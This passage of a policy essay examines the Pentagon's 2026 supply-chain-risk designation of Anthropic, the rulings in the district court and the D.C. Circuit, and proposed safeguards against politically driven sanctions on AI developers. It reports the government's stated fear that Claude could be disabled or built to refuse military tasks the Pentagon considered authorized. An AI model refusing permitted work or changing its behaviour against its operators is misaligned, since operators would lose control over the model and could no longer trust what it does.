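A government could also use these steps to punish a developer it dislikes or protect one it favors. The Center for American Progress fears that this could happen under the current unpublished rules for releases. It imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or secretly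 demand changes to a model's political content.

These examples are hypothetical. The center accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't judge whether it was legitimate while the rules are secret.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best documented dispute began over a contract in late 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he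 would either label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits, treating it as essential to national security.

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. One requires the secretary to state in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." His letter said so, but the government's record didn't show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. An obvious one was to change suppliers, which Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts the designation with winding down the relationship through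 ordinary procurement channels.

The government's defense is that a military can't rely on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. In a memo, the Pentagon said that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. It also accused the company of seeking a say in operations and growing hostile in the press. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates real uncertainty.

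This is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat, because Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. Anthropic could build limits into a future version, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation unlawful under the first statute. She ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. But on September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized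 and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supplier's motive matters. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority thought the second statute covered what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought it covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk just for being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that worry.

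The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

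Anthropic broke no safety rule in this dispute, so the designation was not a sanction of the kind in the table. But it could damage trust in a future AI regulator. If the same administration fined Anthropic for skipping a test, the company and much of the public would suspect it of retaliating again, even if the fine was fair.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

A law listing the violations that lead to each sanction would have helped most. If refusing a contract term isn't on the list, officials have to find a real violation or leave the company alone.

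Written reasons helped only partly. In California, the government's failure to explain milder measures counted against it, but Lin did not rule until almost six months after the designation. An independent panel should therefore hear from the company before a sanction starts or, if the danger is urgent, within days of its start.

An expiry date would have forced the government to reconsider Hegseth's designation of Anthropic, which was permanent. If it had lapsed after 90 days, he would have had to justify it again on June 1. By then the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency, a defense agency, had reportedly begun using the model. That would have made it awkward to argue that the company was still an intolerable risk.

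These safeguards wouldn't reveal favoritism toward a developer that escapes punishment. To expose it, the regulator would also have to publish each confirmed breach it decided not to punish, with its reasons. Macrory's proposed list of completed enforcement actions would not be enough, because a favored company would not appear on it.

The two court rulings also show that officials can get around the protections in one statute by using another, so an AI law with graduated sanctions would not stop a future secretary from using procurement or export rules instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whatever law the government uses. Access to the courts is probably the most important of these, since the president's own party may control Congress. But Congress would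 also have to narrow the procurement statute, because judges who defer to the Pentagon on national security may uphold a designation that an AI law would not have allowed.
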